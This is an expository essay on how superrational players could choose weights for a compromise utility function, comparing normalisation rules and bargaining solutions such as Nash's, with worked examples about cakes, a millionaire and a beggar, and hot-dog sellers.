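An example that Treutlein adapted from Stuart Armstrong illustrates the second part. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and they can spend them on Alice's goal or on Bob's. Each unit spent on Alice's goal gives her a utility of 1. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so a person who spends x units on it gives him a utility of √(2x). His utility still decomposes, because the returns diminish separately for each person's spending. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

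Now suppose a person gives Alice's utility a weight of 1 and Bob's a weight of m. This person will spend m²/2 units on Bob's goal, because beyond that point another unit adds more to the weighted sum if it is spent on Alice's. The table shows the results when Alice and Bob use different values of m and when they use the same one.

| | Alice's spending on Bob's goal | Bob's spending on Bob's goal | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
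|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Alice uses m = 1, Bob uses m = 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Both use m = 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Both use m = 2.1 | 2.205 | 2.205 | 10.59 | 4.2 |

In the second row, both take some account of the other's goal but favour their own. Bob does better than he would without a compromise, but Alice gets no more than before. Both would do better using the same weight of 2.1.

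The waste arises because Alice and Bob trade off the two goals at different rates. In the second row, Bob would gain about 1 unit of utility per unit of resource if Alice put slightly more into his goal, but would lose only about a third of a unit if he put in slightly less himself. If Alice moved 0.1 units to Bob's goal and Bob moved 0.2 units to Alice's, both would gain. They could keep making such exchanges until their rates were equal.

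Geometrically, each person's rate is the slope of their own frontier, the curve of the best utility combinations they can produce alone. A person who maximises a weighted sum chooses the point on the curve where the slope matches the weights. If two people use different weights, they choose points with different slopes, and both could still gain from a different outcome.

The theorem shows that when players use different weights, some other outcome is better for at least one of them and worse for none. It doesn't show that every shared set of weights is better for everyone than every biased one. For example, a large enough m would make Alice lose more than any of Bob's biases in the table would. Choosing the shared weights is a separate problem, which Oesterheld and Treutlein approach differently.

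The second part requires smoothness. A frontier has no single slope at a corner, so slightly different weights can lead to the same point. The cake case has such corners. Someone who uses the weights (1, 1, 1) will send all the vanilla to player 1 and all the strawberry to player 2, and so will someone who uses (1, 1, 1.5). If two players' weights differ in this way, the outcome is still Pareto optimal.

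### The weights that support the cake plan

For any Pareto optimal outcome, the players can also find weights under which no other outcome gives a higher weighted sum of utilities. *A fungibility theorem* proves that such weights exist whenever the set of achievable utilities is convex, as it is when players can divide their cakes freely.

The weights for (6, 4, 2) follow from who eats which cakes. Player 1 has three vanilla cakes, player 2 has one strawberry cake, and player 3 has one of each. Since players 1 and 3 both eat vanilla, a vanilla cake must have the same weighted value for both. Otherwise, giving all the vanilla to one of them would raise u*. Strawberry must likewise have the same weighted value for players 2 and 3. The only weights that meet both conditions are 1, 1/2 and 2, or multiples of them.

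| | Weight | Weighted value of a vanilla cake | Weighted value of a strawberry cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Player 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No cake can add more than 2 to u*, so the six cakes together can add at most 12. The outcome (6, 4, 2) reaches this maximum (6 + 4/2 + 2 × 2 = 12), which confirms that it is Pareto optimal. Oesterheld's first redistribution reaches 11, and keeping one's own cake reaches only 6.5.

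But many other outcomes also reach 12. The weights tell the players to give vanilla to player 1 or player 3, and strawberry to player 2 or player 3, without saying how much each should get:

| Division of the cakes | Utilities | u* |
|---|---|---|
| Three vanilla to player 1, one strawberry to player 2, the rest to player 3 | (6, 4, 2) | 12 |
| All vanilla to player 1, all strawberry to player 2 | (8, 8, 0) | 12 |
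| Everything to player 3 | (0, 0, 6) | 12 |
| Vanilla shared equally by players 1 and 3, strawberry by players 2 and 3 | (4, 4, 3) | 12 |

Two of these divisions leave someone worse off than if they had kept their own cake. Since the players can't communicate, they could end up with either division even though each has adopted the same u* and followed it exactly.

Changing the weights slightly makes things worse, because u* gives player 3 everything if their weight rises at all and nothing if it falls. Oesterheld concludes that no weights reliably produce gains for everyone in this game. Unless there is a tie, each flavour goes entirely to one player, so with two flavours and three players, at least one player gets no cake.

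The players could add a rule for ties, such as splitting every tied cake equally between the players tied for it. This gives them (4, 4, 3), and everyone gains. If they want (6, 4, 2) instead, they have to settle on it by some other means, because the weights support both divisions equally well.

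## Setting the weights by putting utilities on a common scale

The weights 1, 1/2 and 2 in the cake case came from an already proposed division of the cakes. Players who haven't settled on a division need another way to choose weights, and since they can't talk, it has to be one that similar players would also choose. The obvious choice is to give everyone the same weight, but the players must first fix a scale for each utility, because equal weights have no definite meaning without one.

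Suppose player 3 in the cake case values each cake at 5 instead of 1. Player 3 still likes both flavours equally and would make the same choices. With equal weights and the original utilities, maximizing u* gives all the vanilla to player 1 and all the strawberry to player 2. With the new utilities, it gives all six cakes to player 3.

Doubling a player's utility numbers has the same effect on u* as doubling the player's weight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the weights can therefore be built into the scales, making u* a plain sum. Oesterheld calls this passing the buck from choosing the weights to choosing the scales. Only the size of each scale's unit matters, since adding a constant to a player's utilities never changes a decision.

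### Weights that favour one's own goals

A player who gives high weights to their own utility and compatible goals, and low weights to the rest, has evidence that similar players with other goals are also choosing weights that suit themselves. Favoring one's own goals in this way therefore fails for the same reason as Dennis's plan to be the only defector.

The tilting also wastes gains, as in the earlier example of two players who each keep 10 when they could have given the other 12. More generally, a player who gives their own utility a weight of 1 and the other's a weight of w will keep x rather than give the other x + ε whenever ε is less than x(1/w − 1). They pass up every improvement below 25% if w is 0.8, and every improvement below about 5% if w is 0.95.

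Oesterheld works out what impartiality requires in a fully symmetric case. Each of n players can produce either b units of utility for their own goal or b′ units for each of k players picked at random. Their decisions are perfectly correlated, so if one helps others, they all do. Each player then has a k/n chance of benefiting from each of the n decisions, and expects n × (k/n) × b′ = kb′ in total. Helping is better whenever kb′ is greater than b, so a player's own goal gets no priority. If k is 1, players should serve a randomly picked player's goal whenever they can do so even slightly more efficiently than they can serve their own. The calculation assumes that everyone's utility is already on one scale.

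Players can weight goals impartially and still spend more effort on some than on others. If they know very little about what someone wants, that person's goal will seldom change a decision, however high its weight. To check for bias, Oesterheld suggests asking whether superrational players with other goals would plausibly have reached the same decision.

### Harsanyi's equal weights

Harsanyi, whose theorem gives u* its form, proposed giving every utility function the same weight:

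u* = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

He meant this as a principle of social welfare rather than a trade. Two reasons for it are equal treatment and the original-position argument, in which someone must choose a plan before learning which of the n players they will be. If they think each position equally likely, their expected utility is (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, so they do best by choosing the plan with the highest sum. The argument should appeal especially to updateless players, who already choose from a similar point of view.

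But the person in the original position has to know whether a strawberry cake really gives player 2 four times as much utility as it gives player 3. Without a common scale, the average is as arbitrary as the sum. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepted that different people's utilities can't be added unless they are in the same units. A person's choices between lotteries don't show how much an improvement matters to them compared with how much an improvement matters to somebody else.

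Economists disagree about whether anything else can show this. Binmore (2009) remarks in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that there are at least as many views on the subject as authors, and that many people think comparing different people's utilities makes no sense. He thinks rational ethics would have little content if they were right. The economist Lionel Robbins was an influential sceptic in the 1930s.

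Harsanyi replied that people make these comparisons all the time, for example when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He suggested that a person's utility depends on their resources, A, and on the psychological traits, R, that their genes, education and experience have given them. Psychological laws determine the utility as V(A, R), where the function V is the same for everyone. Nobody knows V well, so people will often make mistakes, especially about those from other cultures, but a mistaken comparison still has meaning. He conceded that an outsider may never be able to tell, for example, whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim.

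In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends comparing people's utilities. His unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, an idea he takes from the economist Francis Edgeworth. This unit would be less helpful for players who want something other than happiness, such as a proof of a theorem.

Even a perfect measure of utility wouldn't make equal weights acceptable to everyone. If the numbers in the cake case are true measures of enjoyment, equal weights lead to utilities of (8, 8, 0), and player 3, who would get 1 by keeping a cake, has no reason to take part. Someone who cares about total welfare might accept that result, but player 3 cares only about eating cake.

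### Range normalisation

Players could instead ignore how much anyone enjoys anything and use only the spread of each player's numbers. Range normalisation sets each player's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1 before adding:

vᵢ = (uᵢ − min uᵢ) / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ), and u* = v₁ + … + vₙ.

Rescaling each player's utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives that player a weight of 1 divided by the difference in utility between their best and worst outcomes. Nobody gains influence by writing down larger numbers, and the rule seems to treat everyone alike. It doesn't work if a utility function has no upper limit or no lower limit.

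Oesterheld's main objection is that the rule can leave a player worse off than without a compromise. He imagines a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences. If their preferences count equally, the millionaire devotes half of her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets little in return.

For example, suppose the millionaire has 100 units of resources and the beggar has 1. Each can divide their resources between the two goals, and each person who spends x units on a goal adds √x to the utility of the player who holds it. Without a compromise, the millionaire gets 10 and the beggar gets 1. Both utilities can range from 0 to 11, so range normalisation gives them equal weights, and each person spends half on each goal. Both players then get √50 + √0.5, or about 7.78, so the millionaire loses more than a fifth of her utility. Both would be better off than without a compromise if the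 millionaire's utility had a weight of 1 and the beggar's a weight of 0.3. The millionaire would then get about 10.54 and the beggar about 3.16.

Players with equal resources can also end up with unequal influence. Oesterheld describes one player who wants a rarely attainable state of the world and cares little about anything else, and a second who only distinguishes good states from bad ones. Suppose the first player's favourite state has a utility of 1 and all other states fall between 0 and 0.01. When the favourite state is out of reach, helping the first player adds at most 0.01 to u*, while making a good state two percentage points more likely for the second player adds 0.02. The second player therefore almost always gets their way, and the first has comparable influence only in the rare cases when their favourite state is attainable.

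*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) raises a similar objection. The paper is mainly about how a person unsure which moral theory is right can put the theories on one scale, but the mathematics is the same for players. In its example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a kind of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Under range normalisation, the lie is as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

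A player who adopted range normalisation because it suits their own goals would also be superrationalizing, so their choice would be poor evidence that players harmed by the method will adopt it too.

### Variance normalisation

The variance of a player's utilities is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation, σ, is its square root. Variance normalisation gives everyone the same variance:

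vᵢ = (uᵢ − mean of uᵢ) / σᵢ, and u* = v₁ + … + vₙ.

Variance normalisation gives each player a weight of 1/σᵢ, which depends on all the outcomes and not only the best and worst. For example, suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. If one player assigns 0 to five of them and 1 to the other five, that player's standard deviation is 0.5. If another assigns 0 to one, 1 to one and 0.5 to the other eight, the standard deviation is about 0.22. Range normalisation gives both players the same weight, while variance normalisation gives the second about 2.2 times as much as the first. This partly helps the player whose favourite outcome is rarely attainable.

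MacAskill and colleagues prefer this rule because they think it best gives everyone an equal say. One of their arguments is based on voting power. Suppose a group has already added up many utility functions, and a newcomer joins with a tiny weight, p. Let d be the difference between the newcomer's utilities for two options.

1. The newcomer can reverse the group's ranking of the two options only if the group was nearly indifferent, with its total favouring the other option by less than about p|d|. For small p, the chance of this is proportional to |d|.
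2. To give everyone the same chance of being decisive, a rule must therefore equalise the average of |d| over pairs of options. This is a different rule, called mean absolute difference normalisation.
3. A player also cares how much they gain by being decisive, and that gain is |d|. The chance multiplied by the gain is proportional to d².
4. The average of d² over pairs of options is twice the variance. Equalising the expected benefit of having a say therefore means equalising the variance.

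Treutlein summarises the result as giving all players the same chance of changing the group's choice, but requiring equal chances leads to the rule in step 2. Variance normalisation instead equalises the chance multiplied by what is at stake.

The proof assumes that a player knows very little beforehand. Every option must be equally likely to have the highest group total. A player who knows that most of the others want hospitals built doesn't meet this condition, because options with hospitals are then more likely to win. Almost any pattern of totals must also be possible, and the presence of one option in a decision must not indicate which others are present. Finally, technical conditions require the distribution of totals to be smooth and the expected influence to be finite.

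In another argument, MacAskill and colleagues treat a utility function as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option, and measure a player's say by the point's distance from complete indifference. This supports variance normalisation if distance is measured in a straight line, but range normalisation if distance is the largest gap along any single coordinate. They find straight-line distance more natural but don't regard the argument as conclusive. Someone who worked on the problem with them writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled rule "in a certain sense" failed.

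Players also have to agree on which options to include and how likely each one is, since both affect the variance. If they start from different beliefs, they will calculate different weights. Calculating the spread separately for each decision can also make the compromise's preferences cyclic. Suppose player 1 ranks three options C, B, A from best to worst, player 2 ranks them A, C, B, and player 3 ranks them B, A, C. When only two options are available, normalisation gives each player's preferred option the same advantage, so the majority wins. The compromise then favours B over A, C over B, and A over C. MacAskill and colleagues use an example like this to argue for measuring the spread across every decision a person might face, though they admit that this is much harder in practice.

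### A player who loses from equal variance

Oesterheld called variance normalisation a promising line of research without endorsing it. Treutlein argues against it with a game in which each player has two actions:

| Actions | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ and b₂ | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| b₁ and a₂ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| b₁ and b₂ | −4 | 2 | −2 |

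Without a compromise, the players choose their dominant actions, a₁ and a₂, and both get 0. If all four outcomes are equally likely, player 1's mean is −2 and player 2's is 1. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 1, 1 and 4 for player 1, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 for player 2. Both sets add up to 10, so the variances are equal and the players get equal weights. (Treutlein divides by these sums instead of the standard deviations, which makes no difference here.) The compromise is then b₁ and a₂, which has the highest sum of utilities. Player 1 gets −1, which is worse than the 0 they would get without the compromise. u* would be highest at a₁ and a₂ only if player 1's weight were more than three times player 2's.

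One weakness of the example is that Player 1 already has their best possible outcome at 0, so no weights could have given them a gain, whereas Treutlein elsewhere assumes that every player can gain. The millionaire and the beggar are a better example because a compromise could help both of them. If every way of dividing each person's resources is equally likely, their utilities are distributed identically. The utilities then have the same variance as well as the same range, so variance normalisation also gives them equal weights, and the millionaire again drops from 10 to 7.78. No rule based only on the distributions could give them different weights, even though the two people differ in what each could achieve alone.

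A defender could reply that players should judge the rule before they know their position. In Treutlein's game, someone with an equal chance of being either player would lose 1 in one position and gain 3 in the other, which looks like a good bet if the two players' units are comparable. Treutlein answers that even updateless players, or players who know very little, have some beliefs about how they are likely to fare. A rational player who expects a loss will reject the rule. Ignorance can make the rule acceptable in some cases, but the rule does not guarantee this.

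### Equal gains

Oesterheld proposes making the gains themselves the criterion. The weights should give every player the same expected gain from adopting u*, so that the compromise is equally attractive to everyone. In its simplest form, the condition is that

E[uᵢ | u*] − E[uᵢ | no compromise]

has the same value for every player i, where E stands for expected value. The table applies it to the millionaire, whose weight is always 1, and the beggar.

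| | Beggar's weight | Millionaire's utility | Beggar's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | – | 10 | 1 |
| Equal range or equal variance | 1 | 7.78 | 7.78 |
| Equal gains | 0.17 | 10.84 | 1.84 |

Each player now gains 0.84. Suitable weights exist here because the players' utilities change smoothly as the weights change. Oesterheld suspects that this smoothness is the main requirement. In the cake case, a tiny change in the weights can move whole cakes from one player to another.

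He regards the condition as underspecified, partly because it is unclear what to compare the compromise with. The formula compares it with no compromise, which requires a disagreement point, the payoffs players are assumed to get in that case. A player could instead compare what they expect if they cooperate with what they expect if they defect, or compare the full compromise with one among everybody else. In the donation game, universal cooperation beats universal defection by $33. If others cooperate with a 60% chance when the player does and a 40% chance when the player doesn't, cooperating beats defecting by only $2.60. A player who left while the other nineteen kept cooperating would get $43 instead of $38, so by the last measure the gain from taking part is −$5. Each measure gives every player the same figure in a symmetric game, but the three could produce different weights in an asymmetric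 one.

The formula also doesn't account for how many players share a goal or what they contribute. Once one player with a given goal has joined, a second player with that goal may gain nothing by joining, because the compromise already serves it. Oesterheld therefore suggests making gains proportional to the resources invested in the compromise on behalf of each goal. He mentions the Shapley value, a standard measure of how much each member adds to a group, as a possible model.

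Equal gains also require a common scale, so the original difficulty returns. Any outcome that benefits every player gives equal gains if the players' utilities are rescaled suitably. In the cake case, moving from (3, 3, 1) to (6, 4, 2) gives the players gains of 3, 1 and 1, which become equal if player 1's utilities are divided by 3. Moving to (4, 4, 3) instead gives gains of 1, 1 and 2, which become equal if player 3's utilities are halved.

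As Oesterheld points out, a poor choice of scale does less harm here than in a plain sum, because everyone still gains something as long as the equal gain is positive. Multiplying the beggar's utilities by ten wouldn't change anyone's preferences, but equal gains would then raise the millionaire's utility by 0.95 to 10.95 and the beggar's by only 0.09 to 1.09, measured in the original units.

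## Setting the weights by a bargaining solution

Treutlein avoids the need for a common scale by choosing the outcome before the weights. The players first use bargaining theory to pick an outcome that they all prefer to having no compromise, then work out the weights under which that outcome has the highest weighted sum.

A bargaining problem consists of a disagreement point and a feasible set, which contains every combination of utilities the players could achieve together, including by lottery. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one feasible outcome for each bargaining problem.

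### Bargaining theory for players who never bargain

Treutlein argues that bargaining theory is relevant to superrational players even though they make no offers and sign no agreements. His main reason is that a bargaining solution could be a focal point (also called a Schelling point), an option that players pick because it stands out to all of them. A player who invents a complicated rule has little reason to think that anyone else has invented the same one. But if only one rule meets a few simple conditions, similar players who look for such a rule may all find it. He prefers solutions that economists already know because other players are more likely to have found them too.

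He also thinks that superrational reasoning is somewhat like bargaining. In the donation game, a player could start with the probabilities p and q and then choose a reply. Players in different positions can't separate these two steps as easily, because each has to work out what the other would do while the other does the same.

Some theorists think ordinary people reason this way. Misyak and Chater pioneered the theory of hypothetical bargaining in 2014. According to this theory, people facing a game with several reasonable solutions ask what they would agree on if they could bargain, and then do their part. In *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games*, Radzvilas (2016) finds this a compelling account of how some people identify a mutually beneficial outcome, but concludes that it does not definitively explain how people coordinate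 their actions.

Treutlein's argument has a similar gap, because it assumes rather than derives that players will converge on one solution. He calls the argument informal and says it rests on a judgement of psychological plausibility. He leaves open whether a player can rigorously infer "if I choose this solution, others probably will too". Dependency equilibrium doesn't fill the gap, since it permits many outcomes besides the one he favours.

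Players will also find it harder to converge here than in the donation game, which has only two possible replies. They have to agree on which conditions a good solution should meet, and economists who have read the same papers still disagree about that. A player may find certain conditions more plausible because they lead to a solution that suits them, which would be another case of superrationalizing.

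### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950, John Nash proposed the solution that Treutlein considers the most likely focal point. Let xᵢ be player i's utility in some outcome and dᵢ the same player's utility at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the gains,

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) … (xₙ − dₙ),

among outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point.

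Treutlein applies it to the earlier case of Alice and Bob, who have 10 and 5 units of a resource and get utilities of 10 and √10 (about 3.16) without a compromise.

With a weight of 1 for Alice and m for Bob, each again spends m²/2 units on Bob's goal. Alice then gets 15 − m² and Bob gets 2m, so the product of their gains is

(5 − m²)(2m − √10).

Both gain if m is between about 1.58 and 2.24. The table shows some of the values in that range.

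| Bob's weight (m) | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 2.44 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1.75 | 1.94 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 1.92 | 1.31 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2.20 | 0.16 | 1.24 | 0.20 |

The product is highest when m is about 1.92. Alice and Bob then each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, and their utilities are about 11.31 and 3.84.

The weights that support this outcome are therefore 1 for Alice and 1.92 for Bob. Their weighted gains are equal, at about 1.31 each (1 × 1.31 for Alice and 1.92 × 0.68 for Bob).

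### Why the weighted gains are equal

The two weighted gains match because of how the Nash solution works. Let gᵢ be player i's gain at the Nash solution, and give each player a weight of 1/gᵢ. Everyone's weighted gain is then 1, and the n weighted gains add up to n. These weights also give the Nash solution the highest weighted sum of any feasible outcome:

1. Suppose that in some other outcome the players' gains are h₁ to hₙ, and that the weighted gains hᵢ/gᵢ add up to more than n.
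2. The players could switch from the Nash solution to a lottery with a small probability ε of this other outcome. Player i's gain would change by a proportion ε(hᵢ/gᵢ − 1).
3. For small ε, the product of the gains changes by roughly the sum of these proportions, which is ε times the amount by which the weighted gains exceed n. The product would therefore rise.
4. This is impossible, because the Nash solution already has the highest product.

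The converse also holds. Suppose an outcome has the highest weighted sum under some positive weights, and everyone's weighted gain there is the same number, c. In any other outcome, the weighted gains average at most c. Numbers with a given average have the highest product when they are all equal, so no other outcome has a higher product of weighted gains. Weighting the gains multiplies every outcome's product by the same number, so this outcome also has the highest product of unweighted gains, which makes it the Nash solution.

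This result makes Oesterheld's equal-gains condition precise. On its own, the condition could fit any outcome that benefits everyone. The Nash solution is the only outcome that maximises u* under the same weights that equalise the gains.

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, used the same idea more generally. He accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if some scaling of the players' utilities made it both efficient (the total is as high as possible) and equitable (the gains are shared fairly). As *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution* explains, he treated the weights as exchange rates between the players' utilities. These rates come from what the players can do for one another, so they can be set without knowing how much each player enjoys an outcome.

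If Bob multiplies all his utilities by ten, his gain becomes ten times as large and his weight a tenth as large, so the outcome stays the same. The method also works for the millionaire and the beggar, whatever units they choose. The Nash solution gives them about 10.58 and 3.02 in the original units, compared with 10 and 1 without a compromise.

The method also selects one division in the cake case. With weights 1, 1/2 and 2, many divisions tied for the highest u*, which was 5.5 more than if everyone kept their own cake. Splitting this surplus equally gives each player a weighted gain of about 1.83, and utilities of about (4.83, 6.67, 1.92). The product of the players' gains is about 6.2, compared with 3 for (6, 4, 2) and 2 for (4, 4, 3). Player 1 eats about 2.4 vanilla cakes, player 2 eats about 1.7 strawberry cakes, and player 3 eats the rest. The players still have to work out who sends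 what to whom.

### The axioms behind the product

Multiplying gains may look arbitrary, but it follows from conditions that are easier to defend. Treutlein starts with four:

- **Individual rationality:** no player ends up below the disagreement point.
- **Pareto optimality:** the players leave no possible gains unclaimed.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the zero or the unit of a player's utility doesn't change which outcome the rule selects.
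- **Anonymity:** relabelling the players doesn't change what anyone gets.

Several solutions meet all four conditions, so Nash added a fifth, independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that if the players would select an outcome from a large feasible set, they also select it from any subset that contains it, as long as the disagreement point is the same.

For two players, the proof that only Nash's rule meets these conditions is short. By scale invariance, we can rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the Nash solution is (1, 1). Both gains are then 1, so by the earlier argument no feasible outcome has total utility above 2. Now consider a larger problem in which every division of a total of 2 is feasible. The players' positions in it are identical, so by anonymity and Pareto optimality each must get 1. Deleting the outcomes that weren't feasible in the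 original problem doesn't remove (1, 1), so by the fifth condition the players must select it there too.

With more than two players, Treutlein finds a different fifth condition, from Terje Lensberg, very appealing. It requires that if some players' payoffs are fixed at what the solution gives them and the others renegotiate, the others arrive at the payoffs they already had. Nash's rule meets this condition because the fixed players' gains are constants in the product it maximizes.

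Models of negotiation also support the Nash solution. In one, two players take turns making offers, and each rejection carries a small chance that the talks collapse. The model has a single equilibrium, which approaches the Nash solution as that chance goes to zero. Treutlein hopes that such results carry over to players who never exchange offers. But the players in this model settle because they fear the talks will fail, and superrational players have no reason to fear that.

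Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed condition. In a negotiation, Alice might give up an outcome that strongly favours her if Bob gives up one that strongly favours him. Deleting only Alice's favourable outcomes in advance would seem to take away something she could bargain with, yet the condition requires the result to stay the same. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) shows that relaxing the condition permits a class of solutions, with Nash's as an extreme case.

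### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky criticised the Nash solution because a player can lose when their options improve. Suppose two players get nothing if they disagree, and can otherwise choose among the outcomes (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), or any lottery over them. The Nash solution is (75, 75). If (100, 70) also becomes available, player 2 can get at least as much as before for any given payoff to player 1, and usually more. But the Nash solution is now (100, 70), so player 2 drops from 75 to 70.

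Their alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives every player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could hope for, and makes that fraction as high as possible. In the example, both players could hope for 100 before and after the change, so they get 75 each at first and about 77 each once (100, 70) is available.

Treutlein objects that this solution goes wrong when several players share a goal. For example, suppose that players 1 and 2 have the same utility function and player 3 has a different one. Without a compromise, each player produces 1 unit of utility for their own goal. Players 1 and 2 benefit from each other's efforts, so the disagreement point is (2, 2, 1). Cooperation produces one more unit, which the players can divide between the two goals.

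| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Nash solution | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Each player can gain at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half of the unit to each goal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the players' gains. Two of the three players hold the first goal, so if that goal gets a share s, the product is s × s × (1 − s), which is highest when s is 2/3. (Treutlein's paper misprints player 3's payoff under this solution as 2.3.) Treutlein thinks the first goal should get two-thirds because two-thirds of the players hold it.

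Whether that is an advantage depends on whether the number of players should matter. If one player with twice the resources held the first goal, the Nash solution would divide the unit equally again. An asymmetric version of Nash's rule can correct for this by raising each player's gain to a power before multiplying. Powers of 2/3 and 1/3 would restore the earlier split. The weighted gains are then proportional to the powers instead of equal, which is one way to carry out Oesterheld's suggestion that gains should reflect the resources invested for each goal. But anonymity no longer determines the powers, so the players would have to choose them.

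The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also depends on how one defines a player's largest possible gain. Treutlein uses the player's best payoff in the whole feasible set. Others use the best payoff among outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. For Alice and Bob, the first definition gives about (10.96, 4.02). The second gives about (11.30, 3.85), which is almost the same as the Nash solution.

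Treutlein thinks the known axioms for this solution with more than two players seem contrived. He also found that Google Scholar searches returned more than ten times as many papers on Nash's solution as on this one. He admits that this may partly reflect Nash's fame and his solution having come first, neither of which would make it a focal point for distant civilisations. Multiplying gains is simple, which is a better reason to expect that others would find Nash's solution.

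### Players who can pay each other

The choice between these solutions matters less if players can pay each other and everyone's utility is proportional to money. Any dollar one player gives up then goes to another, so the obvious plan is to maximise the total and share the gains equally. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, note that all the major solutions for two players give the same payoffs in this case, known as the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

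Kalai and Kalai give the example of two hot-dog sellers who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Seller 1 makes $3 per customer and seller 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally. Kalai and Kalai divide every pair of payoffs into a cooperative part, the average of the two, and a competitive part, each seller's difference from that average.

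| Seller 1, seller 2 | Payoffs | Cooperative part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

The beach is the dominant choice for both sellers, and together they make only $400 there. The coco value is calculated in three steps:

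1. Treat the cooperative parts as a game. The sellers want the same thing, so they choose the best cell, which gives them 340 each.
2. Treat the competitive parts as another game, in which one seller's gain is the other's loss. Seller 1 does better at the beach whatever seller 2 does. Seller 2 then also does best at the beach, losing 100 instead of 260.
3. Add the results: (340, 340) + (100, −100) = (440, 240).

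To get these payoffs, seller 1 goes to the beach, seller 2 goes to the airport, and seller 1 pays seller 2 $160. Each makes $140 more than if both had gone to the beach.

If the sellers can't pay each other, the Nash solution is a coin toss between the two plans that send them to different places, which gives seller 1 an average of $420 and seller 2 an average of $140. Compared with both going to the beach, seller 1 gains $120 and seller 2 gains $40, so the weights are 1 and 3. If every dollar for seller 2 counts as three, the coco value of the game is (420, 420) in weighted units, which the coin toss already produces without any payment. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) proves a related result, that Nash's is the only scale-invariant bargaining solution that satisfies an axiom based on this kind of decomposition.

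In a longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai suggest that the coco value could be a focal point for players choosing among the many equilibria of games with contracts. The coco value is simple to compute and is the only value that meets a short list of axioms. One axiom is that having an additional action never hurts a player, though it can in Nash equilibrium. Another is that a player who gets more than the other in every outcome must have at least as high a value.

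The method assumes that the players can make binding agreements, which superrational players can't do. Players who can't talk might still be able to send money, as in the donation game, but nothing would compel seller 1 to send the $160, so the payment would depend on superrational cooperation. The method also works only for two players, because the competitive game has no clear solution with more than two. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a related value for strategic games that matches the coco value when there are two players.

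### Equilibrium or threats

All these solutions need a disagreement point, but players who never negotiate can't observe what happens when negotiations fail. The Nash equilibrium is a natural candidate. If every player's utility decomposes into local utilities, then in equilibrium each player does what is best for their own goals. Treutlein thinks players would plausibly do this if they saw no connection between their choices.

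In 1953, Nash proposed a different disagreement point, now known as the threat point. Each player first commits to an action to carry out if they reach no agreement, knowing that the resulting payoffs will serve as the disagreement point for the Nash solution. The threat point is an equilibrium of this preliminary game. A good threat hurts the other player much more than the player who makes it.

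Alice and Bob have no such threats, since neither can do anything worse to the other than spend everything on their own goal. The hot-dog sellers' best threats are also their equilibrium actions. Treutlein's example of a game in which the two disagreement points differ is as follows, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Bottom | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

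The Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Middle, with payoffs of (3, 3). With this equilibrium as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is (4, 4), and each player gains 1.

But the column player can threaten to play Right, which would lower the column player's payoff by 1 and the row player's by 6 compared with the equilibrium. The row player has no good counter-threat, so the threat point is (−3, 2). The Nash solution is then (2.5, 4.75), which the players reach if the row player chooses Top and the column player chooses Middle three-quarters of the time and Left otherwise. The weights are now 1 and 2, and both weighted gains over the threat point are 5.5. Yet the row player gets 0.5 less than at the equilibrium.

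| Disagreement point | Row player's payoff | Column player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (3, 3) | 4 | 4 |
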